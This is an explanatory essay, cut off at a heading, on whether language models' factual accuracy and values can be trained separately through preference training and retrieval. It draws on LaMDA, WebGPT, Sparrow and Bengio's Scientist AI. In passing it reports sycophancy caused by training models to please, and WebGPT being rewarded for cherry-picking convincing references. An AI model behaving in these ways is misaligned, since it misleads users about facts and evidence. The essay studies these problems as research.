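# Can factual accuracy and values be trained by separate mechanisms?

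## Preference training, retrieval and what separation would mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers want these assistants to make true statements and to behave acceptably on matters that truth alone does not settle, such as which requests to refuse or how to handle a political dispute. Many developers use retrieval to supply the facts and preference training to supply the values. Retrieval finds documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input, so that the answer can draw on current sources. Preference training adjusts the model itself to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate more highly.

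Suppose a user asks, "What is the minimum wage in my state, and should the legislature raise it?" The wage is a matter of record and changes when the law does. Whether to raise it depends partly on evidence about jobs and prices, but also on how much importance a person gives to the interests of low-paid workers, employers and customers. The assistant has to address both parts in one reply, generated from one set of weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts.

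### How preference training works

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text, much of it from the web. The model acquires a great deal of factual knowledge this way, but it continues text instead of answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model outputs George W. Bush and then continues with text about a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

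Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer. Developers keep the same next-token objective but train on example questions paired with good replies. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used roughly 10,000 examples. The resulting model assigns a probability to every possible reply to the wage question. This distribution at the start of preference training is the base policy.

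In the next stage, the model generates two or more replies to a prompt, and a rater, either a person or another AI model, picks the better one. The rater judges each reply as a whole. For example, one reply might give the current wage but curtly decline to discuss the policy, while another gives last year's wage and a careful account of both sides. A rater who does not check the figure may well choose the second reply, despite its outdated wage. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect. It only has to be better than the alternatives, which may all be wrong.

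A reward model then learns to predict the raters' choices. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score, $r(x,y)$, for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. The usual version takes its formula from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If $y_c$ is the chosen reply and $y_r$ the rejected one, then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

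Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training minimises the average of $-\log P$ over all the pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the score ranks replies to the same prompt but does not show whether a reply was preferred for its accuracy or its politeness.

In the last step the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and with too much optimisation the scores go on rising while the replies get worse. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from the base policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

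$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over replies drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes the new policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

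The objective has an exact solution. Dividing it by $-\beta$ and collecting terms turns the problem into minimising the divergence between $\pi$ and a reweighted copy of the base policy. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero only where two distributions coincide, so the best policy is the reweighted copy itself:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

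where $Z(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Actual training only approximates this, but the formula makes the pressure on each reply easy to work out.

Suppose that, of the two earlier replies about the wage, the base policy produces the curt, correct one three times as often as the balanced, outdated one, and the reward model scores the balanced reply one point higher. With $\beta = 0.5$, the reweighting multiplies the odds of the balanced reply by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, so its share of the two rises from 25 per cent to about 71 per cent. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier is about 2.7 and the share rises to just under half. In both cases the outdated wage becomes more common along with the courteous tone, although no rater expressed a view about the wage.

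The same formula implies that a reply the base policy almost never produces stays rare unless its reward is very high. Preference training is therefore a poor way to teach a model that the legislature changed the wage last month, which is a large part of the reason for using retrieval.

Direct preference optimization is a popular method that skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, then trains directly on the comparison pairs, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. The objective is the same, and each comparison still covers a whole reply.

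Current pipelines add more stages, some of which aim at correctness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematical answer or tests a piece of code, and the result serves as the reward. Developers also build comparison pairs, mostly in mathematics, in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is not. The developers' choice of comparisons, rather than the method itself, therefore determines whether preference training targets values.

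### How retrieval works

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) gave the technique its usual name. It combined the knowledge in a model's weights with an external, searchable index of Wikipedia. An index helps with the wage question because an operator can replace an outdated page without retraining anything.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the process from stored document to finished answer. Before a user asks anything, the system splits documents into passages and indexes them. For the wage question, these documents might include pages from a state labour department, news reports and think tank papers. When the user asks, the system may rewrite the question as a better search query. A retriever then scores the passages by how well they match. Some retrievers count shared words,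 which works well for names and other rare terms. Others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so they can find relevant passages that use different wording. Many systems combine both methods, then reorder and trim the results. The system adds the remaining passages to the prompt with the user's question, and the model generates its reply from both.

In this basic design, the weights stay frozen. Retrieval happens only while the system is answering, and the retrieved passages affect its output only while they remain in the input. Developers can instead continue training the model on the documents, but that changes the weights and so affects every later answer.

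A model whose weights are frozen when it answers may still have been trained for the task. Lewis and Perez, for example, fine-tuned their original system. In newer "agentic" systems, the model writes its own search queries. *SAGE* (2026) describes how the results of each query are added to the model's input, after which the model searches again or answers. Developers train this behaviour with example searches or reinforcement learning. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how such training affects when a model searches, how it words its queries and how it uses the results.

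Some of that training is preference training. One method in the survey, GuarantRAG, uses direct preference optimization to favour answers that follow the documents. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024) describes reward models that learn from human feedback on whether a reply keeps to its sources. Preference training and retrieval therefore overlap, even apart from any side effects. The overlap is limited, though, because developers typically exclude the text that a tool returns from the training loss, as Lambert explains, so the model does not learn to reproduce it. They do train on the model's own queries and replies. A model can thus acquire a lasting habit of relying on passages, or of ignoring them, without direct training on what the passages say.

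### Accuracy, grounding, honesty and calibration

Factual accuracy is how often the model's factual claims are true. If the law sets the wage at 15 dollars and the reply gives 15 dollars, the claim is accurate, wherever the figure came from.

An answer is grounded when its cited or supplied sources support it. Kenthapadi and colleagues call a response grounded when every claim in it can be traced to a document in a chosen knowledge base, and they distinguish this from agreement with common knowledge of the world. Suppose the current wage is 15 dollars, but the retriever returns last year's leaflet, which lists 14. The reply "14 dollars" is then grounded but false, while "15 dollars", produced from the model's own weights, is true but ungrounded. Huang and colleagues similarly point out that agreement with a passage does not establish that the passage is reliable.

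A model may cite a correct source for an answer it could have given without retrieval, so a correct citation does not prove that retrieval produced the answer. Tang and colleagues argue that an evaluator can credit retrieval with a correct answer only by showing that the model fails without the evidence and that the evidence changed its answer.

Honesty concerns whether a model asserts what it believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is contested, so the benchmark defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to neutral questions, without pressure to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent across related questions. On this definition, a model that always says the minimum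 wage is 14 dollars when it is 15 is mistaken but honest. It would be dishonest if it said 15 when asked neutrally but 14 when drafting a leaflet for a campaign that wants the wage to look low.

Ren and colleagues use "accuracy" for the match between belief and truth. *Truthful AI* (2021) calls a system "undeluded" if its beliefs are almost all true, and "truthful" if almost all the statements it makes are true. Factual accuracy here concerns statements, so it is closer to truthfulness. The distinction between belief and statement matters when preference training makes a false claim more common, because the training may have changed the model's belief or only its willingness to make the claim. Researchers cannot always tell which. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats honesty as having no operational definition where researchers have no way to tell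 what a model assesses as true.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80 per cent confidence to each of a hundred claims, about eighty of them are true. Calibration error measures how far a model departs from this ideal. A model can answer fewer questions correctly than another model and still be better calibrated. A reliable confidence score helps users decide when to check a claim themselves.

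### What experiments count as values

In reinforcement learning a "value" is an estimate of future reward, and Lambert notes that papers on preference training do not always distinguish this from the moral sense of the word. The moral sense is the relevant one here. It covers normative behaviour, meaning what a model endorses, refuses, favours or judges right, as distinct from what it reports as fact. No experiment measures all of that. Researchers instead measure particular kinds of behaviour:

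- Refusals: whether the model declines a request, for example one for help with building a weapon.
- Stances: which side the model takes on a question that facts alone do not settle, such as whether to raise the minimum wage.
- Moral judgments: whether the model rates an act as right or wrong, for example when an employer underpays staff to keep a failing shop open.
- Social bias: whether the model describes or treats people differently because of the group they belong to, as when it assumes that a nurse is a woman.

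How often a model refuses and what stances it holds can change independently, so a model may refuse more often but hold the same stances as before. Kenthapadi and colleagues also discuss safety and social bias as separate dimensions of evaluation, and they describe the opinions that models reflect as another open problem.

Refusals and stances are also hard to separate cleanly from factual accuracy. A model that refuses to state the wage has failed to supply a fact, so an experimenter who scores refusals as errors will record a loss of accuracy even when the model has only become more cautious. Stances usually rest on factual premises. If a retrieved study gives good evidence that a higher wage would eliminate few jobs, a model may be responding sensibly when it becomes more favourable to a rise. An experiment that only counts changes in stance will not show whether they were warranted.

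### Three senses of separation

"Separate mechanisms" can mean separate training signals, with one set of data or rewards for facts and another for conduct. Google did something like this for its dialogue model LaMDA, using different labels for safety and groundedness. The term can also mean separate effects, where changing either accuracy or conduct leaves the other unchanged. Or it can mean that facts and values are in different components of the network, which a developer could alter one at a time.

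Separate signals do not guarantee separate effects, because both signals may act on the same weights. Let $\theta$ stand for the weights, $A(\theta)$ for factual accuracy and $V(\theta)$ for the conduct score that training tries to raise. A small training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights in the direction in which $V$ rises fastest. To a first approximation, accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta A \approx \eta\, \nabla A(\theta)\cdot\nabla V(\theta).$$

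This product is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles, meaning that accuracy is flat in the direction that improves conduct. It can differ from zero even if the conduct data contain no factual questions. Suppose every comparison concerns matters of opinion, and raters prefer replies that go along with the user's view. A model could learn a general tendency to go along with users, including when a user has the wage wrong. The penalty for leaving the base policy limits the total movement, but it applies to whole replies and does not single out changes to facts.

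Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, but it has a similar problem in the input. A passage retrieved for the wage figure may come from a campaign group and include its argument for a higher wage. The model conditions each token of its reply on the whole prompt, and nothing in the basic design limits the passage's influence to the factual half of the answer.

Holding facts and values in separate parts of a network would make it easier to train one without affecting the other, but would not guarantee it, because training could still change both parts. Some systems do train one component alone. Huang and colleagues contrast a module that only refines search queries, leaving the reasoning model unchanged, with a single policy that learns reasoning and search together. The module and the reasoning model are separate programs, however, so this example does not show how any one network handles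 facts and values internally.

For the user with the wage question, what counts is the separation of effects. The table sets each mechanism against each outcome.

| Mechanism | Values | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Intended effect: the reply discusses the policy in a way that raters approve of | Cross-effect: the reply states a different wage |
| Retrieval | Cross-effect: the reply takes a different side on raising the wage, or declines to discuss it | Intended effect: the reply gives the current wage |

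A cross-effect is a change that a mechanism makes to an outcome it was not meant to change. Separation of effects means that both cross-effects are zero. If developers reward correct answers during preference training and accuracy rises, the rise is not a cross-effect, because they chose not to leave accuracy to the other mechanism.

To fill in a cell, an experimenter has to vary one mechanism and hold the other fixed. This is fairly easy for retrieval, because the same model can answer the same question with and without the passages. For preference training, the experimenter needs versions of the model from before and after that stage. Few commercial developers release both, though some open projects do, including Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. An average change of zero is also weaker evidence of no effect than it seems, because gains and losses can cancel out. If preference training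 corrected the model's answer on ten states' wages and spoiled it on ten others, the accuracy score would stay the same even though users in all twenty states would get a different answer.

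## The case for dividing the work

### LaMDA's separate remedies for safety and grounding

Google treated values and facts as separate problems when it designed LaMDA, a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. *LaMDA* (2022) identifies factual grounding and safety as two key challenges, where safety means keeping replies consistent with a set of human values. Making the model larger did little for safety and left grounding far below human level, so Google's researchers collected separate data for each problem and addressed each with a different method.

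To train LaMDA for safety, Google researchers wrote a list of objectives derived from the company's AI Principles, such as avoiding gory content, slurs and profanity (Cheng and Thoppilan, *LaMDA*, 2022). Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with the model, some natural, some on sensitive topics and some meant to provoke a violation. Other crowdworkers marked whether each reply broke an objective, and the researchers used these labels to train LaMDA to predict whether a reply is safe. In use, the model generates several candidate replies, discards those with a low predicted safety score and ranks the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they are.

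For grounding, the researchers gave the model a search system, a calculator and a translator. The model drafts a reply, sends queries to these tools and rewrites the draft using the results. It learned to do this from crowdworkers who had looked up claims in its conversations and rewritten its replies. In one example, the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31. The model queries "Rafael Nadal's age", gets 35 and corrects the draft. A safety classifier would not be expected to reject the original draft, because a wrong age is not unsafe.

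The two outcomes also had separate tests. The safety score is the percentage of replies that broke no objective, across 1,458 turns from deliberately provocative conversations. Groundedness covers only replies that make claims about the outside world, and is the percentage of those replies whose claims authoritative sources support. The largest model scored as follows.

| Stage of training | Safety | Groundedness | Replies with supported claims, as a share of all replies |
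|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 88.0 | 57.9 | 41.3 |
| After training on quality and safety labels | 94.6 | 67.9 | 50.5 |
| After training to use the tools as well | 95.2 | 73.2 | 62.3 |

Learning to use the tools raised groundedness and changed safety by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance in a test of this size. Google's researchers say their design improved groundedness without reducing safety or quality because the tools revise a reply that the model has already drafted.

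Training on quality and safety labels did affect groundedness, raising it by 10 points before the model had any tools, although none of those labels recorded whether a claim was true. The tools then added only 5.3 points, but this understates their effect because they also increased the share of replies that made factual claims from 74 to about 85 per cent. The share of all replies that made supported claims rose by 9.2 points with the labels and 11.8 with the tools. Even so, the training meant for conduct accounted for much of the gain in groundedness. One network wrote the drafts, predicted the ratings and ran the searches, and the researchers had also trained it to imitate conversations that its own classifiers rated highly.

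*LaMDA* cautions that grounding a reply in a source helps the user judge it but does not guarantee accuracy. In one published conversation, a user has 184,624 apples and gives away 18,371. LaMDA answers that 6 are left and cites a homework website.

### Human preferences about evidence

Human preferences already shaped how related systems from the same period used their sources. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser, collect quotations and write an answer from them. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers with their references. They considered accuracy, coherence and usefulness, but only their overall verdicts were used in training, so a single score covered both how an answer used evidence and how it was written. In the best version, the model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model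 trained on those verdicts picked one. Raters preferred the chosen answers to those written by human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75 per cent of this version's answers were true. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure rewarded models for cherry-picking references that raters would find convincing.

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) asked raters of DeepMind's GopherCite to judge separately whether an answer was plausible, whether the quotation beside it supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. Answers were both plausible and supported for 80 per cent of factual questions and 67 per cent of questions that called for an explanation. When the model declined to answer the third of questions on which its confidence was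 lowest, the figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent. After also testing GopherCite on TruthfulQA, they concluded that a supported claim may still be false. The system did not check whether the pages returned by the search engine were reliable.

Later in 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow separated the signals more fully. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, such as one against threatening statements, and asked people to try to make the model break them. One reward model learned from these attempts to predict rule violations. Other reward models learned which replies raters preferred when shown the supporting evidence. Reinforcement learning then trained a single model on both kinds of score at once. Evidence supported 78 per cent of Sparrow's answers to factual questions, and people who tried to make it break a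 rule succeeded 8 per cent of the time. Even with written rules, the boundary between facts and conduct was hard to draw. The rule against offering financial advice, for example, appears under correctness, although it concerns what the model should agree to do.

In all three systems, retrieval supplied the documents, but the model learned how to use them from people's preferences. The roles of retrieval and training overlap even more in current pipelines, because training also improves accuracy by rewarding correct mathematics and code.

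### Four arguments for the division

One argument is that documents can settle factual questions, but questions of value need human judgment. A rater's opinion adds nothing to a state labour department page that gives the minimum wage, but no page can settle whether the legislature should raise it. Google's researchers accordingly checked LaMDA's claims against reference sources and recruited a demographically diverse group to label its responses for safety. They acknowledge that their safety objectives reflect a US context and that no single set can suit every culture. If facts and values are trained separately, a developer can collect new safety labels for another country and keep the same index of documents. A second argument is that raters are unreliable judges of technical claims. Nakano and colleagues argue that people can judge whether a source supports a claim much more easily than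 whether the claim is true.

Facts also change faster than values. *LaMDA* gives the examples of Nadal's age and the time in California. A model that has memorised the answers will soon be wrong, and constant retraining is impractical because users may ask about anything. Search engines already keep up with such changes, so a model that reads their results can answer questions such as which country won the most medals at the last Winter Olympics. A rule against threatening people doesn't need such updates, so it makes sense to train lasting norms into the weights and have the model look up changing facts in documents.

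Third, people can audit sources. A retrieved passage has an author, a date and a wording that a reader can compare with the reply. GopherCite makes this easier by forcing its quotations to match the source word for word, and anyone can inspect the whole browsing session behind a WebGPT answer. If an assistant gives the wrong wage because it retrieved an outdated leaflet, its operator can find the leaflet and remove it. There is no such record for a tone or political slant that a model has picked up from thousands of preference comparisons.

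The most general argument comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, summarise the classical account. A rational agent acts as though it has beliefs, in the form of probabilities, and preferences, in the form of numbers called utilities. It chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

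$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,U(a,s),$$

where $s$ ranges over the ways the world might be.

Suppose a legislator can either raise the minimum wage or leave it alone. Employers would respond to a rise by cutting either few jobs or many. The legislator assigns a utility of 10 to raising the wage if few jobs go, −20 if many go, and 0 to leaving it alone. If the probability of heavy job losses is 0.2, then

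$$EU(\text{raise}) = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4,$$

and the legislator raises the wage. A new study then moves the probability to 0.4. The expected utility of a rise falls to $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$, and the legislator leaves the wage alone, with the same values as before. A colleague who accepts the original 0.2 but cares more about people who lose their jobs might assign −50 to heavy losses. For the colleague a rise is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-50) = -2$, which leads to the same choice for a different reason. The formula allows any probabilities to go with any utilities, so a system could in principle take the former from evidence and the latter from people.

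### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has proposed the most thorough version of the division, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* states the guiding principle that understanding, however deep, "can be disentangled from preference over how the world unfolds". The Korea Times (2026) reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* that LawZero had received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany.

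The 2025 proposal describes a system with two parts, neither of which has goals. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Bengio and colleagues think a model trained only to predict human text also has no goals, but that preference training typically gives it some. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* likewise argues that training assistants to please causes sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view because it is the user's. The proposal therefore keeps human approval from influencing the component that estimates what is true.

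*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this would work, starting with the data. The dataset records direct measurements, program outputs and mathematical proofs as facts, and almost everything else as statements that someone made. If a think tank writes that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, the dataset records only that the think tank wrote it. The system then has to estimate the probability that the claim is true, treating its truth as one possible explanation of why the think tank wrote it.

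A network called the Predictor then learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a set of starting assumptions on this dataset. Nothing that happens after the Predictor gives an answer is allowed to affect its training, so it can't be rewarded for answers that users or raters like.

The Scaffold, separate code that controls what the system releases, applies the designers' values. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the probability at 55 per cent. Before releasing that number, the Scaffold obtains two more estimates from the Predictor, the probability that releasing it would cause an outcome the designers have listed as harmful and the probability of the same outcome if the system withheld it. If release adds too much risk, the user gets no prediction. In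 this case, a 30 per cent chance that release would cause harm is too high. The Predictor supplies all the probabilities, while the designers choose the list of harms and the acceptable risk.

The Predictor has no moral commitments. Its training data records "Torture is wrong" as something a person said. The Predictor can predict whether an act would violate a given moral principle, but LawZero says it "does not itself care" about the principle. Bengio and colleagues add that if moral claims do have true answers, the system is not guaranteed to find them.

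Scientist AI reverses LaMDA's arrangement, in which training on human ratings shaped the weights and outside documents corrected the facts. In Scientist AI, the weights hold the estimates of fact, and the values are outside the network, where people can read and change them. The proposal thus supports separating facts from values, but it gives little support to doing so by pairing retrieval with preference training.

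The 2026 paper also proves a bound on the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor, one whose release would cause serious harm despite the Scaffold's checks:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The proof groups the possible Predictors by how well they meet the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most by which training can multiply that fraction. If one Predictor in a million were dangerous and training could raise the fraction a hundredfold, the risk would be at most one in ten thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities are small because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm consistently across many questions, and no part of the training rewards that pattern. The bound does not cover misuse, honest mistakes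 or the safety of agents that people might build around the Predictor. The design is also incomplete, since the paper lists requirements for sorting text into facts and records of speech but provides no finished algorithm.

Even a perfect Predictor would sometimes leave a choice between equally accurate forecasts. Suppose employers cut hiring if they hear that it will fall, and keep it steady if they hear that it will stay steady. Either forecast would then come true. Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to the Scaffold, which must follow written criteria that outsiders can audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a related paper on such forecasts, also locates the problem in the Scaffold and looks for a tie-breaking rule that leaves no one any discretion.

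### What separate effects would require

These arguments give good reasons to use different data for facts and values, but each needs further assumptions to show that changing one will not affect the other.

The argument about authorities assumes that raters reward only conduct. Even that is not enough, as the formula for the best policy shows. Split each reply into a factual claim $f$ and a manner $c$, and let the reward depend only on $c$. The probability of the claim after preference training is then

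$$\pi^{*}(f\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \sum_{c} \pi_{\text{ref}}(f,c\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,c)/\beta\big).$$

If claim and manner are independent in the base policy, the sum is the same for every claim apart from the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(f\mid x)$, so $\pi^{*}(f\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(f\mid x)$ and training leaves the probability of each claim unchanged. If they are correlated, training changes these probabilities even though the reward ignores factual claims. This happened in the earlier wage example because the outdated figure was associated with a courteous tone. If the base policy had been right three times in four in either tone, training would not have changed its accuracy. Separate effects therefore require raters who ignore factual claims and a base policy in which truth and manner are uncorrelated. Real preference data may meet neither condition. Retrieved documents would also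 have to change only what the model reports as fact.

The difference in speed matters only if the norms don't depend on facts that will change. Suppose raters favour replies that call a wage of 15 dollars generous, a judgment that depends on current prices. When prices rise, retrieval will update the figures, but the trained judgment will stay in the weights. The model must also rely on a new document when it contradicts what the model learned in training, and preference training can affect whether it does.

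Auditing works only if the cited passage produced the answer, which Menick and colleagues do not try to guarantee for GopherCite. An auditor also needs to know which passages the model left out. A reply about the minimum wage could quote every source accurately but select quotations that favour one side, the cherry-picking that Nakano and colleagues warned about.

The argument from decision theory depends on whether a system has separate probabilities and utilities that a developer can adjust one at a time. Under the classical account, a rational agent acts as though it has them, but it need not actually contain them. The two legislators who leave the wage alone make the same choice for different reasons, so a model trained only on such choices could not distinguish a change of belief from a change of values. Finding out whether language models contain a stable representation of truth, distinct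 from what they favour, requires experiments on their internal workings.

Scientist AI would provide the separate parts by design, but the Scaffold would still have to query the Predictor in words. "Will anyone die?" has a definite answer, while the answer to "Will this cause serious harm?" depends on what counts as serious, which is partly a matter of values. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy guarantee to claims that are definitely true or false. For the guarantee to apply, designers would have to translate every value they want the system to respect into questions with definite answers.

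## The case against dividing it, and the view that separation must be built

One of four objections to the division of labour is that people's choices depend on their beliefs as well as their values, while preference training for values assumes that a rater's choice shows what the rater values. The two legislators, for example, both left the minimum wage alone, but for different reasons. The other objections concern words that both describe and evaluate, the amount of evidence an assertion needs, and the use of one network for both facts and values.

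### What a preference label records

The argument has three premises: a rater picks a reply based on what they believe about each option and how much they care about each of its qualities, the label records only the pick, and different combinations of belief and concern can produce the same pick. If all three are true, a reward model trained on the labels learns a mixture of the raters' beliefs and values, and passes on their factual mistakes along with their values.

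Suppose the minimum wage is 15 dollars. Reply A gives it as 14 and discusses the policy courteously, while reply B gives it as 15 and is curt. Ana cares only about accuracy, but she remembers last year's figure and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that 14 is right. Ben is 90 per cent sure that 15 is right, but he cares a great deal about tone. Let each rater score a reply by the probability that its figure is correct, plus a bonus for courtesy, which is 0 for Ana and 1.6 for Ben. Reply A's lead over reply B is then

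$$\text{Ana: } 0.9 - 0.1 + 0 = 0.8, \qquad \text{Ben: } 0.1 - 0.9 + 1.6 = 0.8.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Ana and Ben each pick reply A 69 per cent of the time. However often they repeat the comparison, a developer could not tell from their labels that Ana has made a mistake and Ben a trade-off. To train values, the developer would want to keep Ben's label and correct Ana's.

Comparing two equally courteous replies would help, because Ana would then prefer the one that gives the wage as 14 and Ben the one that gives it as 15. Even then, the developer has to assume that Ana wants users to get the right figure, since she might know that the wage is 15 and want to mislead them.

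*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is very general. It describes an agent by a reward function $R$, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors. Even an observer who can predict everything the agent will do cannot work out $R$, because for any reward function there is some planner that produces the same behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward entirely.

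Such explanations can't be ruled out as too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the agent wants nothing and just behaves as it does. In another, it wants exactly what it does at every moment and never makes a mistake. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which both the wants and the planner are reversed. For example, Ana may want accurate replies and pick the ones she thinks are accurate, or she may want inaccurate replies and reliably choose against her own wishes.

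The theorem covers behaviour in general, including a rater's choice of reply, so it applies to preference labels. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give the best answer to it. People routinely judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree, so they must share what the paper calls "normative assumptions", which observation alone cannot supply. The wage example needs only the modest assumption that a rater who says the wage is 14 dollars believes it. The developer can then ask Ana for the figure before she sees the replies, or show her the labour department's page and see whether she changes her choice. DeepMind's separate reward models for Sparrow were a step in this direction. The objection is therefore strong against the usual single verdict on a whole reply, but much weaker against preference data that developers collect more carefully.

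### Words that describe and evaluate

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers read David Hume as claiming, in the eighteenth century, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. This gap supports the earlier argument that no document can settle whether to raise the minimum wage.

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (2002) accepts that distinguishing facts from values can be useful, but he objects to treating the distinction as a dichotomy, in which every judgment must be one or the other. His main example is the word "cruel". A parent who calls a teacher cruel is criticising the teacher, while a historian who writes that a king's cruelties provoked a rebellion may simply be explaining events. Philosophers call such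 concepts "thick", in contrast to "thin" ones such as good and wrong, which evaluate without describing much.

Putnam's next premise is that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using the word or a synonym. "Causing deep suffering" does not mean the same thing, because surgery before anaesthetics caused terrible pain, but the surgeons were not normally cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. Putnam concludes that to tell which acts are cruel, a person has to be able to see them from an evaluative point of view, at least in imagination.

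If he is right, neither mechanism alone can determine how a model uses such words. Suppose a user asks whether an employer exploited its staff. Retrieval can supply the hours and the pay, but the model must also judge whether they amount to exploitation, and preference training may have altered that judgment. A retrieved news story that calls the employer exploitative also adds its author's judgment to the prompt as if it were a fact.

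The British philosopher R. M. Hare replied that a thick word has two components, a description and an attitude, and that a speaker can accept the description alone. In one of Hare's examples, a schoolboy hits a classmate who has spat in his face. When the teacher calls this rude, the boy cheerfully agrees. Hare took this to show that the boy could call the act rude without condemning it. Putnam answers that the boy may well think rudeness counts against an act and still believe his classmate deserved it. The remark that it is sometimes right to be rude is worth making only because "rude" is a criticism, whereas nobody needs to be told that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

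The philosopher John McDowell proposed a test that makes the disagreement more precise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* illustrates it with the word "chaste" and an outsider who does not grasp the point of a community's sexual morality. If a plain description fixed what "chaste" applies to, the outsider could learn that description and predict how the community would use the word in new cases. McDowell thinks the outsider could not make these predictions. Hare thought the outsider could, by noticing what the earlier cases had in common.

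A language model trained on millions of uses of "cruel" resembles this outsider, and it may predict new uses fairly well. Hare's supporters could count that as evidence for his view, while McDowell's could say that the model has learned the evaluative point of view from the text. On either account, a model could predict that most people would call an act cruel without itself condemning the act, and LawZero's Predictor relies on this possibility.

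Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka offer a more careful two-part analysis. On their account, calling a distribution of goods "just" means saying that it is good and that it has certain unspecified properties that make any distribution with them good. This separates the evaluation from the description, but anyone who applies the word still has to judge which properties make a distribution good. So a developer could train a model to state the hours and pay first and give its verdict separately, but the documents could not determine the verdict. The argument does not apply to statements without thick words. Putnam himself counts "robins have feathers" as purely descriptive, and the figure for the minimum wage is purely descriptive too.

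### How much evidence an assertion needs

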